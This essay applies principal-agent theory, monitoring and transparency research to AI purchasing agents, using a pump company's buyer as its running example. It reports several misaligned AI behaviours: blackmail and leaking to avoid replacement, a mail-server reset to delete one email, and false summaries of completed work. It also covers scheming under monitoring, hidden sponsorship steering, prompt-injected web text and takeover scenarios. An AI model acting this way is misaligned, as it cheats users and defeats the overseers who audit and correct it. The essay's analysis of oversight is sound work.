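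Letting the principal see outcomes can also do harm when one kind of mistake is worse than another. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that it may push an expert towards whatever is most likely to be right. A buyer who thinks a cheap pump casting has a 90 percent chance of holding should still refuse it if a burst pump would flood a hospital. But if he wants the director to see him proved right as often as possible, he will accept it.

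### When the director can't ignore what she sees

Suppose careful work costs the buyer €90 worth of trouble a month. The director can't pay him for it, only threaten a penalty that hurts him without benefiting the company. She judges him by cracked deliveries, which happen in 10 percent of months if he is careless and 1 percent if he is careful. Care lowers his chance of a penalty by 9 percentage points, so the penalty has to be 90 / 0.09 = €1,000. A careful buyer still suffers it one month in a hundred and loses €10 a month on average.

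She could instead use software that tracks how busy he looks at his desk. It flags him in 60 percent of months if he is careless and 30 percent if he is careful. The penalty now needs to be only 90 / 0.3 = €300, but a careful buyer loses €90 a month on average. In general, if c is the cost of care and a bad signal appears with probability q₀ without care and q₁ with it, the average loss is

c / (q₀/q₁ − 1).

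In *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, Zhu (2019) writes that information like the software's has strong incentive power, because a small penalty is enough to motivate workers, but weak statistical power, because good workers often fail the test.

A director who has both kinds of information might do best to promise to ignore the software. But if only she sees its results, nobody can check whether she keeps that promise. Once the contract is in force, she gains by letting the software influence her verdict, because fear of it makes the buyer work harder. He foresees this, so he takes the job only if the contract limits her power to punish him, and he then works less because he has less to fear.

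Zhu's main result is that giving a principal more information can eliminate the agent's effort. If she privately sees rare bad events, her best contract can bring out a great deal of effort. If she also receives a continuous, noisy stream of information about how hard the agent works, her best contract leaves her no way to punish the agent, who then does nothing.

Zhu's remedy is to sample the work less often, so that each observation covers the overall result of a longer period. Recording everything but looking at the recordings only once a quarter doesn't help, because the director would still have the same noisy detail to use against the buyer. The company could also let both sides see the evidence, for instance by showing the buyer his own file, and have them agree beforehand how it will count, since Holmström's theorem assumes those conditions.

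This result is theoretical and depends on how firmly the principal can commit herself. In earlier models of private monitoring, where she could commit more firmly, better monitoring never did harm.

### Initiative and candour

A complete file also makes it easier for the director to overrule the buyer. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished the right to decide from actual control over a decision. The director may have the right to choose suppliers, but if only the buyer knows the foundries, she usually approves what he proposes. As she learns more, she decides for herself more often, and he gains less from learning about the foundries.

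Suppose she identifies the best supplier herself with probability E. If she doesn't, the buyer can propose his favourite, which is worth b to him. When she knows the answer, his research makes no difference, so research that succeeds with probability e gains him (1 − E) · b · e. If the effort costs him b · e²/2, his best choice is e = 1 − E. Suppose also that his favourite is the best supplier for the company 80 percent of the time. The company then gets the best supplier with probability

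E + 0.8 · (1 − E)².

| Director identifies the best supplier | Buyer's research succeeds | Company gets the best supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 25% | 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 25% | 80% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

With these invented numbers, a director who knows the answer in half the cases gets worse results than one who never knows it. She does better only if she knows it in more than three-quarters of cases, even without counting her own time.

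The director can't easily promise to stay out of the buyer's decisions, because once she knows of a better supplier she will want to use it. Aghion and Tirole pointed out that a manager with too many subordinates may get more initiative from them because she has no time to overrule them. The company could also let the buyer place orders up to a certain value on his own and keep the director from opening the file until the castings have arrived.

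Records can also change what people write and say. A buyer who expects an auditor may collect a third quote he doesn't intend to use, copy the director into every email and word his memos to avoid blame. This takes time and makes the file less useful, because the auditor can't distinguish the documents the buyer relied on from those he added for protection. The buyer may also stop writing down vague doubts about a foundry, even though those doubts could have warned a colleague.

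The US Supreme Court made a similar argument in 1974, in a case about President Nixon's tapes. As Prat recounts, the Court defended some secrecy for presidents because people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The Court based this claim on human experience, and economists have since tested it on a committee of central bankers.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

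Before the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, warned Congress that publication would reduce the public record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets rates, since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while the congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later did the same for new ones.

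The discovery of the transcripts is useful to researchers because it surprised most members and was unrelated to how well they were debating. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used it to test whether members who care about their careers disagree less when outsiders can read what they say. The committee's formal votes are nearly unanimous, so the researchers used what members said before voting. Meade had recorded 1,205 cases from the 1989 to 1997 transcripts in which a member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. Members voiced less disagreement after they learned of the transcripts. In a column quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008), Meade and Stasavage wrote that transparency had "deadened the debate".

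But a comparison of debates before and after 1993 can't rule out other causes. The economy changed, and the Clinton administration appointed more academic economists. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore also compares members with different amounts of experience. A newcomer has more to prove than someone who has worked in the Federal Reserve system for 20 years, so publication should affect newcomers more, whereas a recession affects everyone's debate. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had similarly observed that young presidents with careers to think of and families to support opposed the governors less strongly.

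Hansen and colleagues followed the 19 members serving at the time of the discovery, from four years before it to four years after. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a program to sort the vocabulary into 40 topics according to which words tended to occur together. They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members began by presenting their views of the economy, which they had spent weeks preparing. Later, Greenspan set out the policy he favoured and the others responded, with less opportunity to prepare.

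| Measure | Economy: all members | Economy: extra change for newcomers | Interest rates: all members | Interest rates: extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | none clear | +30% | none clear |
| Statements | none clear | none clear | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | none clear | none clear | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

The columns for newcomers show how much more they changed their behaviour than colleagues with 20 more years of experience did, as a percentage of the average before the discovery.

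In the discussion of interest rates, members gave longer speeches with more figures and argued less. Newcomers brought more data to the discussion of the economy and raised a wider range of topics than before. This is consistent with what economists call the discipline effect, in which publication makes people prepare harder. But once Greenspan had stated his position, newcomers spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept to fewer topics. Based on the topics each member discussed, the researchers estimated that newcomers became 3.5 percent more likely to agree with him, relative to their experienced colleagues.

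That last result is fairly weak. When the researchers used Meade's own record of who had disagreed, the difference between newcomers and others was not statistically significant. They also repeated the analysis with a false discovery date of October 1990 and, as expected, mostly found no effect. However, newcomers' extra use of numbers when discussing the economy was almost as large after the false date as after the real one, although it could have been due to chance. The drop in newcomers' questions and statements about interest rates is better evidence that they held back.

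To find out whether discipline or conformity mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured influence. They counted a member as influential if colleagues later took up the topics the member had raised, and gave more weight to colleagues who were also influential. From one meeting to the next, newcomers' influence on the committee rose by 1 to 6 percent relative to that of experienced members, and their influence on Greenspan by 2 to 12 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They concluded that the gain from better preparation was larger than the loss from conformity.

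That is plausible, but it goes somewhat beyond what they measured. Colleagues may take up a topic that doesn't deserve their attention, and the measure misses objections that nobody raised. The researchers say their findings don't imply that US monetary policy improved.

The transcripts also leave out what members said outside the meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. A committee whose meetings are on record may move more of its debate into such conversations. These conversations probably don't explain the findings about newcomers, though, because the findings became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except Greenspan.

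### What to record, who sees it and when

The committee's two discussions suggest publishing prepared arguments and keeping open debate off the record. Hansen and colleagues point to the Bank of England, whose rate-setting committee used to debate freely on the first day of its meetings and read out prepared statements on the second. In August 2015, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first.

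The pump company could similarly keep the quotes and a short signed explanation for every large order, without recording the conversations where the buyer and engineers compare foundries. But the company should decide in advance what stays off the record. If the buyer could decide, he could hide files and claim they never existed. Test results for the castings are especially worth keeping, because they give the buyer a reason to visit foundries and let the director judge his choices by how they turned out.

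Someone who cannot overrule the buyer, such as a colleague in finance, could check the file for favouritism. The colleague could show the buyer anything suspicious and tell the director only about problems that the buyer's answers don't resolve. The director then learns of misconduct without being tempted to take over each purchase.

Prat's theory implies that a principal should not see an action before seeing its consequences. He reports that more than 30 countries had open-government codes, and all of them allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. In Sweden, citizens had no right to information about a public decision until the government implemented it.

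However, if the buyer is taking gifts, a company that leaves the file closed for a year may overpay for a year. The company can avoid much of this cost by checking his honesty before his skill. Missing quotes, undeclared gifts and orders split to stay under his limit are signs of misconduct whether or not the castings hold, so the colleague in finance can look for them within days. The director can wait until the pumps have run for a year to judge whether the buyer chose well, and then look at all his orders together, because a single bad casting may be bad luck.

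## How far the principal-agent problem fits AI systems

Suppose the pump company gives its buyer's job to an AI agent that reads quotes, emails foundries and places orders. The agent can't accept a trip to a football match from a supplier, and it has no sister who owns a foundry. But the company still can't see how the agent weighed the quotes, and the castings may still cost 8 percent too much. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats the economics of principal-agent problems and the law of agency as robust frameworks for dealing with many of the risks of such systems. How much these frameworks help depends on which of their assumptions about people also hold for software.

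| Assumption | Where the theory uses it | Does it hold for an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has aims of its own | The buyer's bias towards larger orders | Partly |
| The agent dislikes effort | The cost of effort, V(a), in Holmström's pay model | Not by design |
| The agent responds to pay and penalties | The bonus that a dishonest buyer loses | Not in the usual sense |
| The agent can refuse | The condition that he does as well as he could elsewhere | Only as far as its developer trained it to |
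| The agent serves one principal | The single loss that the company tries to reduce | Rarely |

### Aims and habits

People bring their own values to a job, but LaCroix argues that an AI system has only the objectives people program into it, so it has no initial conflict with its principal. A conflict can still arise because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite experiments in which language models, the systems behind most AI agents, made choices as if they had consistent preferences, as well as work that questions whether those preferences are stable. They think AI agents optimise something, but that we can't be sure what it is.

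The delegation model applies to any agent that orders 20 tonnes too many, whatever the reason. But the company can correct for the excess much more easily if it comes from habit than if the agent is pursuing an aim. A human buyer who knows that the company discounts his figures will exaggerate more, which is why asking him and then deciding left the company with a loss of 0.061. An AI agent that adds 20 tonnes out of habit will keep adding 20, so the company can deduct 20 and lose nothing. Even if the excess varies at random between 0 and 40 tonnes, deducting 20 leaves a loss of only 0.013, less than half the loss under the best cap.

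The company needs records of what the agent ordered and what it should have ordered to calculate the average excess. Records have no similar use with a human buyer, who would notice the deduction and adjust to offset it. If an AI agent did the same, the original problem would return.

### Effort, pay and refusal

Most people dislike work, but Hadfield and Koh point out that developers can, at least ostensibly, design an AI agent's objectives so that it doesn't shirk, which would make monitoring its effort unnecessary. In Holmström's model, such an agent's cost of effort would be zero, so a fixed wage would be enough and the principal wouldn't have to compensate anyone for bearing risk.

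Unreliable work remains a problem, however. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a 2026 evaluation of 14 leading agents in which reliability had not improved as much as accuracy over 18 months. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. Effort also still costs money, because somebody has to pay for the computing. In another study the paper cites, the amount of text that one model processed for the same programming task varied up to thirtyfold between runs. If a provider charges the pump company a flat monthly fee, the provider saves money whenever the agent does less. Cheong and colleagues mention that a provider could favour itself by secretly throttling resources for lower-paying users. The pump company's supplier would then be shirking, even though the model itself has no reason to.

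An AI agent normally receives no wage and has no savings or career. Cheong and colleagues conclude that liability can't deter it, but they infer this from how people build and run these systems and did not test it in an experiment. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) that provide some evidence on threats. Models from every developer tested resorted, in at least some cases, to acts such as blackmail or leaking information to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Replacement, which is also the main threat against a human buyer, did affect the models' conduct in these simulations, but made it worse. The scenarios left the models no honest alternative, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary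 work.

Training is the closest equivalent to pay. A developer scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training changes the agent itself, whereas a bonus only gives the buyer a reason to act differently. Training therefore works whether or not the agent believes a promise, unlike the pay schemes that Stole described.

An AI agent can't resign for a better job, so the company doesn't have to match outside offers. The agent may still decline a task because its developer trained it to. The law expects human agents to carry out lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones, and Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents are unreliable at both. AI agents overlook instructions when a request has many conditions or a conversation gets long, and people can bypass their safeguards fairly cheaply.

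This weakens a protection that the pump company had without paying for it: a dishonest buyer who wanted a false delivery note had to find a warehouse clerk willing to lie. If an AI agent keeps the warehouse records, the buyer may only have to find wording that gets the agent to produce the false note.

### Several parties behind one agent

A traditional buyer had one employer, but according to Cheong and colleagues, several parties jointly shape an AI agent's behaviour. They include the developer, the deployer and sometimes a firm that runs the model on its servers. The user can't see or change most of what these parties have done. Agency law assumes that a principal controls the agent, but here control is spread across the model, the developer's safety filters, the deployer's hidden instructions and the tools the agent uses.

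Outsiders also have more influence over an AI agent than they would over a person. A foundry might buy a human buyer lunch to influence him, but it can influence a model through the text of its web page. The model processes that text in the same way as its user's instructions, and can't reliably distinguish who is entitled to instruct it. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails, with bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. In another case, someone obtained an administrator's access just by using a false display name. Cheong and colleagues conclude that such systems can't give anyone undivided loyalty.

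Human agents often serve more than one party too. An estate agent may act for the seller and the buyer of a house if both give informed consent. With an AI agent, the user may not know who the other parties are. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives an agent may reflect without the user noticing.

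Undivided loyalty would not always be desirable either. Cheong and colleagues concede that an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules to serve its user could be dangerous. The pump company can reasonably demand that a foundry's payments to the provider not influence the agent's choice, but it can't reasonably demand that the agent help it defraud a customer. The agent's loyalty should therefore have limits, and the company and the provider have to agree on those limits before either can say that the agent broke them.

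### Where divergence comes from without a wage

Hadfield and Koh compare the objective a developer sets in training to an incomplete contract. A developer can't score every situation correctly, just as the pump company can't write down what its buyer should do in every situation. A human buyer fills many of the gaps with norms he shares with his employer. He knows without being told not to give the year's orders to a foundry that is about to go bankrupt. A model can fill gaps only with what it learned in training.

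If a developer scores a purchasing agent by the savings in its files, training will strengthen whatever lowers the recorded price, including buying castings that crack later. The score resembles the bonus that made the human buyer stop visiting foundries, but he knew that quality mattered, and the AI agent may never have learned that. Removing the bonus was the remedy for the human buyer. If the AI agent hasn't learned that quality matters, that remedy has no equivalent, and the developer has to add quality to the score.

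Training can also have effects that no incentive explains. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to put security flaws into computer code. Afterwards, the model suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin, which it had not done before the training.

Users also leave gaps in their instructions. Someone who asks an agent to delete one email assumes it will keep the others, but in another case that Cheong and colleagues report, an agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single message. The gaps grow as instructions become more general. Hadfield and Koh mention a proposed instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, which leaves nearly everything to the agent. They add that the resulting mistakes don't distort market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent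 and average out to zero. The mistakes no longer average out if many companies' agents all prefer the same marketplace.

Commercial interests are the most familiar source of divergence. The foundry that used to buy the lunches could pay the firm that deploys the agent. In tests by Wu and colleagues (2026), cited by Cheong and colleagues, most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The promoted services included predatory ones, such as payday loans, when the deployer's instructions called for them. Stocker and Lehr expect that companies may redirect some of their advertising money to AI developers as agents take over web browsing from people.

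An auditor who suspects a human buyer can start by asking what the buyer gained. When the buyer is an AI system, that question still helps to uncover a payment from a foundry to the deployer. But it does not help the auditor find a badly chosen training score or a vague instruction, because nobody gains from those.

### Personal agents and wealthy users

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, September 2026) found that AI assistants diverged from their users' interests even when nobody had instructed or paid for it. The experiments tested 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families as personal assistants recommending flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. The researchers fixed a catalogue of 200 options for each task so that sellers could not change the prices for different users. The flights cost between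 $91 and $883.

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these five characteristics had two levels, and the 32 users covered every combination, so the researchers could compare rich and poor users who were the same in the other four respects. In some runs the assistant could look up the user's characteristics, and in others it had to infer them from emails. For example, a message headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 in one version and wages of $31,400 in the other. Some assistants received no personal information at all.

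Every user made the same requests, such as "Find me a flight". The assistant searched the catalogue and recommended five options. The researchers then compared the average price p of the recommendations:

Δ = E[p | rich user] − E[p | poor user].

In about 325,000 trials, 8 of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to richer users in every task where enough of their answers were valid. The table shows the gap, Δ, for six of the models, first when the assistant could look up all five characteristics and then when the researchers hid one.

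| Model | Flights, nothing hidden | Flights, finances hidden | Insurance per month, nothing hidden | Insurance per month, job hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $284 | $317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $217 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $191 | $210 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $122 | $171 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $56 | $77 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $6 | $17 | $20 |

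Hiding the user's finances nearly closed the gap, while hiding the job often widened it, perhaps because the models then relied more on the financial information that remained. The two smallest gaps had different causes. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30 percent of trials, whereas GPT-5-nano found the information but made little use of it.

Compared with assistants that knew nothing about the user, the models recommended flights that were on average $85 more expensive for rich users and $51 cheaper for poor users. The insurance they recommended cost $172 more a month for rich users and $14 less for poor users, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

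The effect also appeared when the assistant could read only emails. When it could read all ten emails in the inbox, the average gap for flights was about a third of the gap with direct access to the profile. But for some models, the gap was larger when the assistant could open only two emails. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 with two emails and $59 with all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern and chose the two financial emails first in 97 percent of trials. The researchers suggest that the other emails dilute the financial information when the model reads them too.

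A more expensive recommendation isn't necessarily worse, since rich users may well prefer a direct flight with more legroom, and the experiments didn't measure how satisfied users would have been. The most important test is therefore the one in which users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. This is strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash may disregard a clear request, but much weaker evidence that the other two models may. The assistants rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else.

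Priyanshu and colleagues call the pattern "adversarial delegation", but they don't assume that an agent has intentions or even preferences. They measure only how its recommendations change with the information it receives. They suggest that a model may take "cheapest" to mean cheapest among the options that suit someone with the user's income, but the experiments can't confirm this explanation. The experiments also used invented people, a single request at a time and only two levels of wealth, so the gaps may differ with real users.

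Unlike principals in the usual theory, the users supplied the relevant information themselves, and it affected the recommendations in a way they had not asked for. A user who sees only her own results can't notice this because she doesn't know what the assistant would have recommended to someone poorer.

The most effective remedy after hiding the finances was a price cap, which is also the simplest remedy in delegation theory. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users can set a cap without knowing why the agent favors more expensive options.

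### Old theory or new

Rauba and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping the theory. They argue that a system in which a supervising model divides a task among other models is a principal-agent problem whenever those models hold information the supervisor lacks and their goals differ from the supervisor's. Each model reads material that the others never see, and nobody can look up its reasons in its billions of internal numbers. A supervisor that read everything would have to repeat much of the work, so delegating would save little.

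The evidence for conflicting goals comes mostly from experiments on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues an aim other than the one it was given. Rauba and colleagues class a model that already acts against its instructions and conceals it as a case of hidden action. They compare a model that behaves well during testing so that its developer will release it to a job applicant who hides what he is like to get hired. Economic theory assumes that agents consistently maximise something, and critics object that real people don't. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption may suit AI models better than people, because developers explicitly train models to optimise an objective.

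These parallels are more useful for describing what can go wrong than for choosing remedies. Rauba and colleagues illustrate the theory with a gold miner whose effort nobody can see. A $100 bonus for finding a rich deposit makes him work hard, which raises his employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. They leave open what would replace the bonus for a language model, and list reputation systems and audits triggered by unusual behaviour among the topics researchers should investigate.

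Even a basic remedy like having a second person check a decision may not carry over to AI systems. It works best when the two people decide independently, but Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same AI agent may make the same mistakes. If the pump company's buying agent and its checking agent run on the same model, the checking agent may miss many of the buying agent's mistakes.

Hadfield and Koh therefore advise against applying the old economic models to AI agents unchanged. They think there is too little evidence about how AI agents behave, and that findings about today's agents may not apply to the next ones. Small differences from human behaviour can also grow when many agents interact. If the pump company relied on a standard model, it would spend money on preventing laziness, which may not exist, and overlook a fault in training, which the model leaves out. Their advice allows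 continued use of the theory but requires testing each assumption before relying on a result that depends on it.

A harder question is whether the theory applies to agents far more capable than their principals. The economist Robin Hanson raised this question in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, his response to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems gradually gain influence at humanity's expense. Hanson objected that he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency problems that supported losses on that scale.

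Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, replied that the literature mostly doesn't cover the question. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists usually study the opposite case, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. Most models also assume that courts can enforce the contract, and that the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if she can't see which one he takes.

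The last assumption rules out the danger that worries many AI researchers. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson an example in which a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide. She expects it to capture carbon, but the agent knows of a chemical reaction that also reduces carbon dioxide and indirectly kills everyone, and the contract rewards it for using that reaction. Garrett thought economists had neglected such cases because the conclusion follows so immediately from the assumptions, and he warned against treating that neglect as evidence that such things can't happen.

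Christiano said that his scenario didn't need unusually large losses from delegation. The harm would come later, when AI systems used the influence they had gained. Principal-agent models measure what an agent gains from the job, but not what the agent does with those gains afterwards.

Hanson replied below the post that he had claimed only that those who expect AI to be radically different bear the burden of argument. He added that one can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions. That is a fair reply to the general complaint that the models are fragile, but a weaker one to the complaint about unknown actions, because a model that assumes the danger doesn't exist can't be evidence against it.

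This gap in the theory matters less for the pump company's purchases, because the company can list nearly everything an agent with access to its order system can do. Carlier and Davidson note that the theory of delegation, unlike most agency theory, does not involve wages, and they compare its limits on the agent's choices to confining an AI system. They doubt that it tells us much about very capable systems, because it assumes that the limits hold. That assumption is reasonable for a purchasing agent when the order system rejects anything over 80 tonnes, but not for a system able to find unforeseen ways around the limit.

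### What takes the place of deterrence

A human buyer behaves better if he expects an audit and could lose a bonus. If penalties don't affect an AI agent this way, records can still change its later behavior once somebody reads them and corrects the agent.

Suppose a fault in training makes the agent overpay by €400 on one order in ten, and an audit costs €20 and always exposes and recovers an overpayment. Each audit then recovers €40 on average, so the director has a reason to carry it out without the advance commitment she needed with a human buyer. But the agent might behave differently when it expects a check, which is what Rauba and colleagues mean when they treat scheming as a response to imperfect monitoring. In that case, she would again have to commit in advance to random audits.

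Correction has the disadvantage that it starts only after something has gone wrong. If the company audits a share p of orders and an audit exposes a bad one with probability q, the average number of bad orders up to the first exposure is

1 / (pq).

With p at 20 percent and q at one half, that is ten bad orders, or €4,000 in overpayments. An effective threat would have prevented all ten. An AI agent can also place many orders in an afternoon, like the one that placed forty at inflated prices before the monthly review. A company that relies on correction should therefore read the records soon after each order, or make the agent wait for approval once its spending passes a limit.

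After finding a fault, the company can narrow the agent's permissions itself, for example by lowering the spending limit or cutting off the information that causes the fault. It first has to identify the right information. In the experiments on personal agents, hiding the users' finances nearly eliminated the steering, but a company that hid their jobs instead would often have made it worse.

Retraining can remove the fault, though usually only the developer can do it. One correction can reach every copy of the agent, whereas warning one human buyer does not improve the others. But the developer learns only about the faults that auditors find. If audits miss half of the bad orders, training treats those orders as good, and the agent may learn to make the kinds of bad purchases that audits miss. A developer can guard against this by keeping some closely examined orders out of training and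 testing the new version on them. Rauba and colleagues caution that adjusting training rewards has not so far stopped models from developing goals such as self-preservation.

Replacing an AI agent helps less than dismissing a dishonest buyer, because the new model may have the same fault. Priyanshu and colleagues found that models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families steered different users in very similar ways, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95. Larger models were no safer, and for flights the gap rose from $13 with GPT-5-nano to $74 with GPT-5-mini and $107 with GPT-5. A company should therefore run a new model on its old orders and compare the results before switching.

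*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the authority to act for someone from the operation of the agent. Different parties may control the two. The pump company can withdraw the agent's authority to buy castings, while the vendor that runs the agent decides whether to shut it down. If the vendor does nothing, the same fault can keep costing the vendor's other customers money.

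Liability can give the vendor a reason to act. The firms behind an AI agent have their own aims, know things their customers don't and can lose money, so they fit the theory much better than the agent does. Suppose a foundry pays the deployer €100 for every order the agent sends it. A contract could make the deployer pay €5,000 for each such order that is discovered, a penalty few employed buyers could afford. If an audit of such an order has a 50 percent chance of exposing the payment, the earlier formula gives an audit rate of 100 / (0.5 × 5,000), or 4 percent.

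The customer first has to establish which firm was responsible. Cheong and colleagues point out that the same harmful result could come from careless testing, a risk a firm knowingly took, or a restriction it added to prevent something worse. Outsiders can't distinguish these causes without records of how each firm shaped the agent. They suggest holding firms strictly liable for certain kinds of harm, or making the firm that controls the evidence prove its case. The second idea resembles the ruling against the goldsmith who didn't produce the jewel.

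Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every AI agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or firm that is responsible for it. But they note that the law rarely holds people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control. They also discuss making the agent a legal person, as companies are, with assets that a court could seize. Seizing those assets would compensate the pump company for its overpriced castings, but it would deter the agent only if the prospect of losing them changed how it buys.

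## What the records of an AI agent can prove

The pump company has to establish what its AI buying agent did before it can correct the agent or claim money from the firm that runs it. Suppose the company asked the agent to get quotes from three foundries for 40 tonnes of castings and to take the cheapest offer with delivery by 15 April. The agent bought from foundry A at €2,160 a tonne and wrote in its closing summary that this was the best of three offers. A month later, the purchasing director heard that foundry B would have charged €2,000 a tonne, so the company overpaid by €6,400.

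### Six layers of record for one order

| Layer | Who writes it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions | The company, the deployer and the developer | What they asked of the agent and what they allowed it to do | How the agent interpreted them |
| What the agent read | Outsiders such as the foundries; the agent's software saves a copy | Which quotes and web pages the agent had before it ordered | Whether they were true, and which of them affected the choice |
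| Reasoning trace | The model | What the model wrote on the way to its decision | Whether the text contains what drove the decision |
| Tool calls | The model writes each request; the software around it logs the request and the reply | What the agent tried to do, and in what order | Whether the action took effect elsewhere |
| Logs of other systems | The mail server, the order system, the bank, the foundry's computers | What happened on those systems, and from which account | Who or what was using the account, and why |
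| Closing summary | The model | What the agent claimed to have done | Whether it did it |

The director needs the instructions first, because otherwise she can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or never had one. She has the company's own request, but probably not the deployer's hidden instructions, which might favour certain foundries. The exact wording also matters. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders during simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, but attacked much less often when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

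Suppose the log of tool calls shows that the agent emailed A and B at 10:02, had both replies by 10:40, ordered from A at 10:45 and never wrote to foundry C. In the saved copy of its reply, B offers 40 tonnes at €2,000 for delivery on 10 April. The closing summary was therefore false on two points, because the agent had only two offers and took the more expensive one.

AI agents are known to give false summaries of their work. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes simple deception, such as pretending to have completed a task, as the most common kind of failure in deployed models. Like the human buyer's monthly summary, the agent's closing summary reports what was done but doesn't prove it.

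She also has to consider that one model wrote several of the layers. Suppose the agent skips a quote on one order in ten, and its summary still claims all three in 80 percent of those cases. After reading such a summary, she should put the chance of a missing quote at 8 percent. If the reasoning trace mentions three quotes too, and would repeat the false claim nine times in ten, the chance only falls to 7 percent. The mail server's log is much more useful. If it wrongly shows a third email in only one such case in a hundred, finding that email there brings the chance below 0.1 percent. (These figures assume that all the records are correct whenever the agent did get three quotes.)

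The mail server's records can't show why the agent chose A. Saved copies of what the agent read may help, if the software made them at the time, because a foundry can change its web page the next day. Suppose A's catalogue page contained a sentence telling AI systems to ignore rival offers, like the planted text that misled the manufacturer's agent described by Darapaneni and colleagues. The copy would prove that the agent read this sentence, but not that the sentence affected its choice.

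The company can test the page's influence in a way it could not with a human buyer. It can give the same model the same instructions and documents again, a hundred times with A's page and a hundred times without it. If the model picks A in 60 runs with the page and 20 without it, the page accounts for about two-thirds of those 60 choices, because (60 − 20) / 60 ≈ 0.67. Nobody can tell whether the page caused this particular order, but the company hardly needs to know that to decide whether to block the page. The test requires a copy of everything the agent received and access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

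### How a hash chain works

The director's conclusions depend on nobody having edited the log since the order. A hash chain can reveal such edits. A hash function turns any text into a numeric code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text that gives it too. In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the code before it, so every code depends on the whole log up to that point.

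A toy rule for computing each entry's code is to multiply the previous code by 17, add the new figure, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The first entry has no previous code, so zero is used instead.

1. The log records A's quote of 2,160. Dividing by 997 leaves 166.
2. It records B's quote of 2,000. The sum is 17 × 166 + 2,000 = 4,822, which leaves 834.
3. It records the order, worth 86,400. The sum is 17 × 834 + 86,400 = 100,578, which leaves 878.

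Now suppose someone wants to hide the overpayment and changes B's quote to 2,200.

| Entry | Original figure | Original code | Changed figure | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's quote | 2,160 | 166 | 2,160 | 166 |
| B's quote | 2,000 | 834 | 2,200 | 37 |
| The order | 86,400 | 878 | 86,400 | 290 |

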